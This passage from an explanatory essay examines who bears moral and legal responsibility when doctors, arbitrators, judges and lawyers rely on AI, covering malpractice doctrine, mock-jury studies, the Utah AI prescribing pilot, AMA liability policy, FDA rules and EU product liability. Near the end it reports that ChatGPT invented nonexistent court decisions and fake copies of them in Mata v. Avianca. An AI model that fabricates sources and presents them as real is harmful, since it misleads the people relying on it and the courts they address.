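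In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare*, Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues (2024) describe how responsibility might be shared in a hospital. They interviewed 15 people about using AI to check feeding tubes, which staff pass through a patient's nose into the stomach. Up to 3% of tubes end up in the airways, where feeding can be fatal. They argue that hospitals should build AI into their existing safeguards, such as guidelines and routine reviews, rather than treat it as a separate tool for a person to verify. This seems sensible, because no one employee then has to catch every mistake. However, interviews about proposed tools can't show whether patients would be safer.

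These replies leave a smaller gap than the one Matthias described. Sometimes the developer tested the program well, the hospital monitored it, the doctor checked what could be checked, and the program still missed a cancer. Nobody deserves blame for that, but the same is true when a careful radiologist misses one. Matthias points out that society already uses taxes and insurance to pay for accidents that are nobody's fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his argument as one of degree, in which it is less reasonable to hold people responsible when they have less direct control. On that reading, a doctor who had little control may still deserve a little blame.

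According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias now thinks closing the gap means tackling large technology companies. That suggests a different problem from the one in his original argument, because a powerful company may be clearly responsible and still avoid the consequences.

### Blaming the nearest person

People may also blame someone who doesn't deserve it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed it.

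Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Misled by other readings, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted. Early news reports mostly blamed human error. Elish points out that managers had ignored a recurring blockage in the pipes and had skimped on testing valves.

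She finds the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed 228 people, and in the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The car's safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

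These cases are good evidence that blame can concentrate on the nearest person, but they don't show how often it does. Elish chose accidents that illustrate her idea, and the operators in them did make mistakes. Federal investigators found that the Uber driver had been looking at her phone, so she had more control than the term "crumple zone" suggests. The investigators also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and found that its software wasn't designed to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. The driver probably deserved some blame, but it is hard to see why she should be the only one convicted. A stronger test would compare blame with control across many accidents, including those that investigators blamed mainly on the manufacturer.

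The British breast screening study shows how the same thing could happen in medicine. When arbitrators overruled the software and the woman had cancer, anyone reading the record later would see that the AI had flagged a possible cancer and a person had dismissed it. But in many of these cases the software had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to reject the mark.

### Four versions of the lung case

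Suppose the 61-year-old woman does have cancer, and only the software's recommendation and the doctor's response vary. The software advises either a biopsy, which is right, or leaving the shadow alone, which is wrong.

| | Doctor follows | Doctor overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Software advises a biopsy | Cancer found now | Cancer found a year late |
| Software advises leaving it alone | Cancer found a year late | Cancer found now |

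The woman suffers the same delay in two of these cases, but many people would blame the doctor more for overriding good advice than for following bad advice. This is reasonable because a biopsy recommendation from a reliable program is evidence of cancer, so the doctor who overrode it had more warning and needed a better reason.

The doctor might have had a good reason to override the software. Suppose the woman mentioned pneumonia in the spring, the software had no record of it, and the shadow looked like a scar. Most patients with that history and that shadow would not have cancer, so the override was a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Equally, the doctor who overrode bad advice may have found the cancer by luck, since a doctor who orders a biopsy for everyone would have found it too.

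Two doctors who each follow the software without looking at the scan are equally careless, even if one receives good advice and the other bad. They deserve equal criticism, although only the patient of the badly advised doctor may be owed compensation. Judging doctors by results would let the lucky one keep skipping the scan.

Whether a recommendation seems right or wrong depends on when someone judges it. If the risk is 4% and the patient's threshold is 5%, leaving the shadow alone is the best choice. About four in every 100 such patients will still have cancer, and the software will look wrong in hindsight. A hospital that investigates only those four cases would wrongly conclude that the software had made mistakes.

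### Relying on a colleague

Doctors often defer to each other. A family doctor who receives a radiologist's report doesn't normally read the scan again, and few people would blame the family doctor for something the radiologist missed.

One reason is that the family doctor can question the radiologist, who may say how sure they are, or change their mind after hearing about the pneumonia. Language models can answer questions too, but Ghafouri's tests showed that a program's explanation of its reasoning can make an error harder to notice.

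The other reason is that the radiologist answers for the advice. If the report was wrong, they will have to explain it and could lose their licence. The family doctor has handed over some role responsibility along with the work. If the hospital replaces the radiologist with software, somebody else has to take over that responsibility. Unless the hospital or the developer accepts it, it will probably fall to the family doctor, who can't read scans as well as a radiologist.

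A hospital can measure a program's error rate on thousands of scans, while few family doctors know how often a particular radiologist is wrong. A doctor may therefore have better grounds for believing the software than for believing a colleague, and still be in a worse position if the software's advice is wrong.

### Judgement that rules reserve to people

Some tasks stay with people because a rule or custom requires it. Pasquale argues that health care and education need autonomous professionals at their core to balance the interests of the patient or student against those of society and the institution's finances. This is a general argument for keeping professionals, and the case for leaving a particular task to them varies by task.

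A doctor needs the patient's consent to perform a biopsy. The best argument for having a person ask for it is that the patient then gives her consent to someone who must stop if she changes her mind, and who may notice that she is frightened or that a relative is pressuring her. The best argument against is that asking for consent mostly means explaining risks and answering questions, which a program can do at any hour, in the patient's own language, for as long as she likes. A person isn't needed for the explanation, but whoever performs the biopsy has to respect the patient's decision.

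A person who loses a case or is refused treatment can challenge the decision only if they know the grounds for it. Those grounds should come from whoever actually decided. The only reason a judge who deferred to software can sincerely give is that the software is usually right. One objection is that human reasons are unreliable too. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment, for example, mentioned the sympathy that apparently influenced them. Language models' explanations can also mislead, but researchers can rerun a model with one fact changed to see whether it mattered, which they can't do with a judge. A machine's reasons may therefore be easier to test, although someone with the power to change the decision still has to hear the challenge.

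Showing mercy means treating someone less harshly than the rules allow, out of concern for them. On one view, a program that takes a year off the sentence of every prisoner over 70 is only applying a more lenient rule, because mercy has to come from someone who could justly have punished the person and who understands what the punishment would be like. But the prisoner gets the same year of freedom either way, and a judge's mercy can depend on whether the judge likes the defendant. The argument for requiring a person is still stronger for mercy than for consent or reasons, because a system of rules needs someone who can set a rule aside in a case nobody foresaw. That person need not decide the ordinary cases.

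Judges have power over people who never agreed to it. They get this power by appointment or election, they can lose it, and they live under the same law as the people they judge. A defendant may reasonably want to be judged by someone in that position. However, a legislature could authorise a program to decide small claims and let the losing side appeal to a judge. Without such a program, the man with the credit card debt gets about four minutes of a court employee's time. Public acceptance of a program's authority is a political matter and could change, whereas the argument about mercy probably won't.

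### When a signature is empty

A signature can show that someone reviewed a decision, and it can also show who has agreed to answer for it. It is no evidence of review if the signer would have signed even when the recommendation contained the kind of error the review is supposed to catch.

This happens when the people who sign a decision lack the material to find an error, the time or skill to use that material, or the freedom to refuse to sign. An attorney at the Los Angeles court usually spends four minutes on a file. Reading the whole file in that time would allow about four seconds a page, so the attorney could realistically check only the passages that the software cites.

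When a judge signs a decision without reading the file, a clerk may still have read it properly. But if the judge relies on the clerk and the clerk relies on the software, no one has checked the decision. Reviewers rarely overriding the software doesn't prove that this has happened, since its recommendations may nearly always be right. A court could find out by adding a few files with known defects, without telling the reviewers which ones, and counting how many they catch.

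Signing a decision without reading it can still have some use. If doctors know they will have to answer for a program's mistakes, they have a reason to insist on a better program. This works only if they can refuse to use the program. If they can't, they become what Elish calls a "liability sponge" for the hospital.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Since October 2026, Utah has been testing what happens to responsibility as human review is reduced. An app from the company Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face and can prescribe acne treatment. The price starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Patients consent in the app before it scans their face.

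The state has kept the risks low by letting the app prescribe only treatments applied to the skin and requiring it to block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser says the company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of review.

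| Stage | What physicians do | Who can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription | Either physician |
| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The app's built-in limits, or a pharmacist |
| Later patients | One physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or referral | The app's built-in limits, or a pharmacist |

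To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and forbids it to disclaim liability in its terms of service for harm that the AI's output causes. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the company must carry insurance for such harm or self-insure, and that every prescription is issued under the licence of a physician, who is the prescriber of record. Patients can still sue for malpractice.

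In the first stage, the two physicians control each prescription and can look at the case before deciding. If they approve a cream that the patient's answers plainly ruled out, they deserve blame, and the company is responsible for recommending it. In the second stage, the reviewing physician can't prevent a bad prescription but can be blamed for failing to notice it a few days later.

By the third stage, no physician will look at most prescriptions, but each will still carry a physician's name, so the name won't be evidence that a physician reviewed it. The prescriber of record may fairly be blamed for agreeing to this arrangement, or for ignoring a pattern of errors in the monthly sample. Blaming the physician for one bad prescription outside the sample would create a moral crumple zone. Responsibility for that prescription belongs mainly to the company that designed the limits and the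 officials who let physicians stop checking every case.

The evidence for that decision will be limited. Physicians who review a prescription the AI has already written may agree with it partly because they have seen it, so 95% agreement could overstate its accuracy. Even if none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. Monthly sampling can also miss errors. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong in a way that causes no reported side effects, a 10% sample has about a 35% chance of including none of the ten. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be much harder to accept for drugs that can do lasting damage.

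The state controls each step towards lighter review, but may not have to pay if a step goes wrong. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which covers an earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions, Doctronic agrees to protect state officials from claims arising from its work.

In *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, Sunil (2026) quotes the physician Eric Bressman as saying that the earlier pilot amounted to giving "something that is not human a medical license". The state's AI office denies that it licenses AI companies to practise medicine. Both are partly right, because a medical licence permits a doctor to treat people and also makes the doctor answerable to a board that can take it away. Utah has given the software something like the permission,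 while the company and its physicians remain answerable.

### An AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents. The developers trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, and both sides must choose to use it (Mayer Brown, 2025). The AI summarises the case and drafts an award (Gorer, 2026, *AI Arbitration*). A human arbitrator then revises the draft if necessary and authorises it.

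Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* calls this a supervised workflow and "not a robot judge". In Utah's terms, the workflow stays permanently at the first stage, but with one reviewer instead of two. The arbitrator holds the role and can change the award, so they deserve blame for approving a draft that misreads the contract. The losing side will rarely get compensation, because US law generally protects arbitrators from being sued over their awards.

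Whether the arbitrator really reviews the draft matters more here than it does for acne, because a wrong award is harder to notice. A patient whose skin gets worse can complain, and a physician will look at the case. A complaint from the losing side is weaker evidence of a mistake, since that side would probably complain about a correct award too. Aceris Law objects that the assurances of fairness rest largely on confidence in the institution rather than independent scrutiny. The association could respond by publishing how often its arbitrators change the drafts and how many planted errors they catch.

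The arrangement is easier to defend because the parties agreed to it, and two building firms can decide for themselves that a cheap, quick answer is worth some risk of error. That reasoning gives much less support for using a similar system in debt cases, where the lender has chosen to sue and the borrower has not replied.

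## Who is liable when a clinician follows or overrides AI

Patients who want compensation for a doctor's mistake usually have to prove negligence. A doctor is liable in negligence only if the patient was harmed, and even a conscientious doctor can owe a great deal for one bad decision.

### What the patient has to prove

Suppose that the 61-year-old woman's doctor overrode advice to do a biopsy, and a scan a year later showed that the shadow was cancer. To win her case, she would have to establish five things:

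1. Duty: the doctor owed her reasonable care. Accepting her as a patient is enough, so the two sides seldom argue about this.
2. Standard of care: what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances.
3. Breach: her doctor fell short of that standard.
4. Causation: she would have been better off if the doctor had met it.
5. Harm: she suffered an injury or loss that the law compensates.

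US and German courts both require a duty, a breach and a causal link for malpractice liability, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The courts differ in how they establish what competent care is. In the United States, each side hires medical experts, and a jury usually decides whom to believe. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

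Doctors promise careful treatment, not a cure, so a missed cancer is not in itself a breach. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* adds that nobody has yet settled what counts as "reasonably diligent" use of AI.

Courts traditionally based the standard of care on what doctors normally do. Some US states now ask what a reasonable physician would do, according to Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. That lets a jury find that normal practice wasn't good enough. Washington state's Supreme Court reached that conclusion in 1974 about eye doctors' practice of not routinely testing people under 40 for glaucoma. A 32-year-old woman had lost part of her vision, and the court held her doctors liable because the test was cheap and harmless. Few courts have gone as far, but the same reasoning could make a hospital liable for not using an accurate,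 inexpensive program, even if most other hospitals didn't have it either.

Some claims fail even when the doctor was plainly careless, because the patient cannot prove that the carelessness caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott*, a 2005 British case, a doctor had wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless. The delay in treatment cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The patient lost the case because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Courts in some US states award damages for the lost chance itself.

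*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that opaque software makes causation harder to establish. This matters much more if the woman sues the developer, because she has to show that a fault in the program produced the wrong advice. In a claim against the doctor, she only has to show what an earlier biopsy would have found.

### Eight scenarios

Lawyers began applying these rules to AI before there were any cases. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out eight scenarios, based on whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its recommendation is correct, and whether the doctor follows it.

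| AI advises | Advice is | Doctor | Patient receives | Result | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows | Standard care | No injury | No |
| Standard care | Right | Overrides | Nonstandard care | Injury | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows | Standard care | Injury | No |
| Standard care | Wrong | Overrides | Nonstandard care | No injury | No |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Follows | Nonstandard care | No injury | No |
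| Nonstandard care | Right | Overrides | Standard care | Injury | No |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Follows | Nonstandard care | Injury | Yes |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Overrides | Standard care | No injury | No |

The doctor is liable only when nonstandard care leads to injury. The AI's advice doesn't change this, so a doctor worried about lawsuits should always give standard care. In *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Ridley quotes the conclusion that AI is legally safest as a "confirmatory tool".

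AI can improve treatment only when it recommends something different from what the doctor would have done. Suppose 100 patients need a cancer drug, and the standard dose is right for 95 of them and too low for the other five. Software recommends a higher dose for four of those five and, wrongly, for one of the 95. Two patients get the wrong dose if doctors always follow the software, compared with five if they always give the standard dose. But under the 2019 analysis, always following the software exposes a doctor to one successful claim, while always giving the standard dose exposes them to none.

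The analysis fits treatment better than diagnosis. A recommended dose is an alternative to the standard dose, but a mark on a scan is also a warning that a competent doctor would look into. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. A radiologist who dismisses a flag may therefore have less protection than the table implies.

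### When using AI becomes standard care

According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected that doctors would first be able to defend nonstandard treatment by pointing to the AI's advice, and that courts would hold them liable for rejecting that advice only much later. They thought AI could eventually become part of the standard of care, MedTech Dive reports.

The radiologist Saurabh Jha says in MDedge that if competent hospitals all used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs, a doctor who didn't use it and missed a clot could be at legal risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that medicine has not reached this point, because adoption is uneven and failing to use AI is not yet negligent.

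*AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 81% of doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, used AI professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. But the average doctor had only 2.3 uses for it, and the standard of care concerns particular tasks. The 81% includes doctors who use AI to write up notes, so it is not evidence that competent doctors use AI to find clots.

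Clinicians may not be expected to follow AI even where using it becomes standard. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists called back fewer than four in ten of the women whom the software rated as extra-high risk. An expert witness could cite this as evidence that competent radiologists often dismiss such warnings. The standard would then be to consider the AI's advice and have a good reason for departing from it, which is close to how doctors already treat a colleague's opinion.

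### Mock jurors and missed findings

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but the settlement depends partly on what a jury would probably decide. In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 members of the public act as jurors in two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a radiologist had missed lung cancer and the patient died.

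The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one of which mentioned no AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. The table gives four results for the brain bleed.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
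| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% of jurors in the lung cancer case sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the AI's finding alone made jurors harsher.

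Some of that harshness is reasonable because the radiologist had a warning, but how much is reasonable depends on how often the warnings are false. Suppose software reads 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a bleed. It flags 18 of the 20 and also 60 healthy scans. Of its 78 flags, 60 are false, a false discovery rate of 77%. Of its 922 all-clears, two are wrong, a false omission rate of 0.2%. A radiologist using this program sensibly has to dismiss many flags, but a juror hears about only one flag and already knows that it was correct.

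Telling jurors about the AI's error rates made them more lenient to the radiologist. Bernstein thinks that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. That is plausible when the AI flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed. When the AI missed it too, jurors who learn that its all-clears are seldom wrong may also conclude that the bleed was unusually hard to see. Either way, a radiologist's lawyer has good reason to show the jury the figures.

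### Reading the scan twice

The same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. They recruited 282 people for another version of the brain bleed case, in which a 50-year-old patient arrives at hospital with signs of a stroke. The radiologist reports no bleed, although the AI has flagged one, and a drug given for the stroke makes the bleeding much worse.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports how participants judged two versions of a malpractice case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again after seeing the flag. With a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) with two readings. The true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points.

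Two readings brought the figure down to about the level for a radiologist working without AI. Jurors may have taken the first reading as evidence that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion. They could fairly consider this, because negligence depends on the care a doctor takes and not only on the result. But a hospital could adopt two readings for their effect on juries without finding any more bleeds. Veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's predictions were about as accurate as those who saw them from the start. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* also notes that such workflow changes have costs.

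None of these participants had to reach a verdict with other jurors after days of testimony. Doctors win most real malpractice trials in the United States, but more than half of the mock jurors sided with the patient even when there was no AI, so the differences between versions are more informative than the percentages themselves.

If real juries react similarly, doctors have a reason to order tests that their patients don't need. For example, if a missed cancer would be nine times as bad for a patient as a needless biopsy, she is better off having a biopsy only if her risk of cancer is above 10%. If fear of a lawsuit makes a miss 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy for her doctor, the doctor will order one at any risk above 5%. At a risk of 7%, she gets a biopsy that she would be better off without.

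### Jurors and treatment advice

Tobia and colleagues had asked a related question in March 2020, using a scenario adapted from Price and colleagues. A hospital's AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. Her doctor either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms her. The researchers recruited a representative sample of US adults and analysed answers from the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision.

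Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with new groups in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. In the table, a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed AI, standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
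| Followed AI, nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Overrode AI, standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Overrode AI, nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points. The AI's advice therefore affected the rating more than standard care did, whereas the 2019 analysis gives the advice no weight. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, doctors gained no protection from rejecting that advice and giving the standard dose.

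Both effects were smaller among US adults in 2023, at 0.42 points for following the AI and 0.29 for standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasise that the overall pattern held, but an American doctor who overrode advice to give standard care lost 1.90 points in the first experiment and 0.71 in the second. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the difference may come from changes in the sample and question wording.

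German physicians rated the doctor's decisions more favourably than either public did. They were just as willing to accept a nonstandard dose as a standard one if the AI had recommended it. That could help a doctor who followed unusual advice, since such physicians act as experts in German courts. However, these physicians worked at four academic hospitals and may be more comfortable with new treatments than court-appointed experts are.

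Neither experiment included a doctor who had no AI, so both are better evidence about following and overriding AI than about using it at all. They also used a single case without competing expert witnesses. In a real trial, an oncologist would explain what five times the normal dose of a chemotherapy drug can do, and jurors might then give more weight to standard care than these participants did.

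### Hospitals and developers

An injured patient can often sue someone other than the doctor. A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs, and may itself have been negligent if it bought a program without checking that it worked on patients like its own. A claim against the developer is harder. Stanford HAI (2024), which reviewed 803 court cases involving software, notes that it is difficult to prove an error was reasonably foreseeable when a system is opaque.

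Contracts can also protect the developer. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama case about a death after heart screening, in which the software developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Public opinion may also shift responsibility towards doctors. Bettelheim's article on mock juries reports that Johns Hopkins University researchers found people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Elish calls this pattern a moral crumple zone.

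In October 2026 the AMA published a framework that gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patients when much of a system's development and deployment is outside their control, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses. Under such a clause, a hospital might agree to cover the vendor's costs if a patient sues, even when the vendor's product failed.

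In November the AMA adopted a policy that goes further and asks for new state and federal laws:

- Physicians would have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- Developers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA wants claims for AI errors to fall on manufacturers and vendors instead of going through malpractice suits against physicians.
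- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product.

One objection is that doctors who can't be liable have less reason to check. In 1947, a US appeals court proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose that looking at the scan takes $10 of a doctor's time and prevents $500,000 of harm in one case in 5,000. The check prevents $100 of harm on average, so the doctor should do it, and the risk of having to pay for the harm gives them a reason to. Finding a flaw in the program's training data might take a doctor hundreds of hours, but the developer can look for it once on behalf of every patient. Placing all the liability on the developer would encourage the developer to look for such flaws, but it would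 remove one of the doctor's reasons to look at the scan.

The AMA's condition that physicians use a product as intended partly answers this. If the instructions require the doctor to look at the scan, a doctor who doesn't look gets no protection. The AMA also gives the example of AI that uses incomplete laboratory results to make a plausible recommendation, which the physician may have no way to verify. Holding that physician liable wouldn't lead to a better check.

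But a physician who couldn't reasonably have found the error has not breached the standard of care, so negligence law should already protect them. The shield mainly adds protection against juries that get this wrong, and against the cost and worry of being a defendant. The mock-jury results suggest that jury error is a real concern, but they support giving jurors the AI's error rates at least as much as removing doctors from the case. A shield could also leave patients worse off unless lawmakers change developers' liability at the same time. If the law protects the doctor and the licence protects the developer, as it did in Alabama, an injured patient may have nobody to sue.

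### The FDA's independent-review test

US regulation also depends on whether a doctor can check the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many programs, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
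2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that analyses the woman's lung scan fails the first condition, however well it explains its results, but one that uses her written record to suggest causes for her cough might qualify for the exemption. The developer would have to tell her doctor, for instance, which facts the program used, how it works in broad terms and how well it performed in testing. The doctor also needs time to consider this information, so the exemption is a poor fit for emergencies.

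In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software giving one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, did not qualify. But in January 2026 it said it would not enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

The test is whether the doctor can review the recommendation, so a list of sources on the screen can satisfy it even if a doctor with 30 patients waiting never opens one. A doctor who follows an exempt program's mistaken recommendation may find it harder to blame the software, because the exemption is based on the doctor being able to check it. A patient's lawyer could argue that a competent doctor would have checked. But neither the exemption nor FDA clearance of a non-exempt program determines by itself whether the doctor was negligent.

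The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, Bettelheim reports in the article on the AMA's policy. Device makers want the agency to keep its current approach, while hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union has made it easier to claim against developers. A directive adopted in 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it is built into a scanner or runs on a remote server. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older rules still cover earlier products, so for several years patients' rights may depend on when a hospital's software was put on sale.

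Under the new rules, a patient has to prove that the software was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider how it changes through updates or continued learning.

Most patients would be unable to prove a defect in a neural network, so the directive helps them in two ways. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or the link is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

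Suppose software misses the woman's cancer. One miss doesn't prove a defect, because even good software misses some cancers. If she shows that the software missed shadows near the ribs far more often than the developer had stated, she has a much stronger claim, and she could win without showing that her doctor did anything wrong.

The directive leaves claims against doctors to national negligence law. A doctor who carelessly followed defective software could be liable alongside its developer. A hospital that substantially modifies a program, perhaps by retraining it on its own patients' data, can also take on the manufacturer's liability.

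### What courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a ruling on whether a doctor was negligent in following or overriding a modern AI recommendation. The closest decisions concern older or different software. Stanford HAI's review found 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, many of them outside health care. Tacconelli and colleagues used invented cases partly because there were too few real ones to study.

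*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article in which Daniel Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. English courts will probably ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, the test they have used since 1957. Judges can reject a practice that other doctors accept if it has no logical basis, so showing that doctors always follow the software might not be a sufficient defence.

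Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and not to cite the recommendation itself as the reason. For the woman with the shadow on her lung, the note might read "pneumonia in spring, shape suggests scar, repeat scan in three months". If the shadow turns out to be cancer, her lawyer can challenge those specific reasons, and an expert witness can say whether a competent doctor would have made the same choice.

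## What the law requires of lawyers, judges and officials who use AI

A lawyer can be punished for a false citation that misled nobody, whereas a doctor who follows bad advice owes compensation only if it harmed a patient. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the side whose brief misstated the law won, but the judge still ordered the lawyer who signed the brief to pay $2,500. Judges and officials rarely face such penalties. The law controls their use of AI mostly by limiting what they may leave to it.

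### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal civil case certifies that they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. They must form that belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

This certificate concerns the lawyer's own inquiry, so a program's search can't satisfy it. A colleague's search can't either, because the US Supreme Court held in 1989 that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty. Whether the lawyer used AI makes little difference. In July 2026 a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay some of the other side's legal fees and referred him for possible discipline, because he had cited two non-existent opinions and at least five non-existent quotations and would not explain where they came from. The judges suspected AI but said they expected accurate work even if he had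 made up the citations himself, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026).

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has checked a program's summaries against a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read the rest. But lawyers must not rely on the program alone for work that calls for professional judgement, and they must correct any false statement of law they have made to a court.

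Checking a sample works for contracts because a small error rate may be tolerable across thousands of documents. Sampling is not enough for a brief, because each citation is a separate statement to the judge and the lawyer certifies all of them, including any left unchecked.

### From *Mata* to the sanctions of 2026

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawsuit against an airline. One lawyer researched the law with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief. The brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, the two lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the cases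 instead of admitting the mistake.

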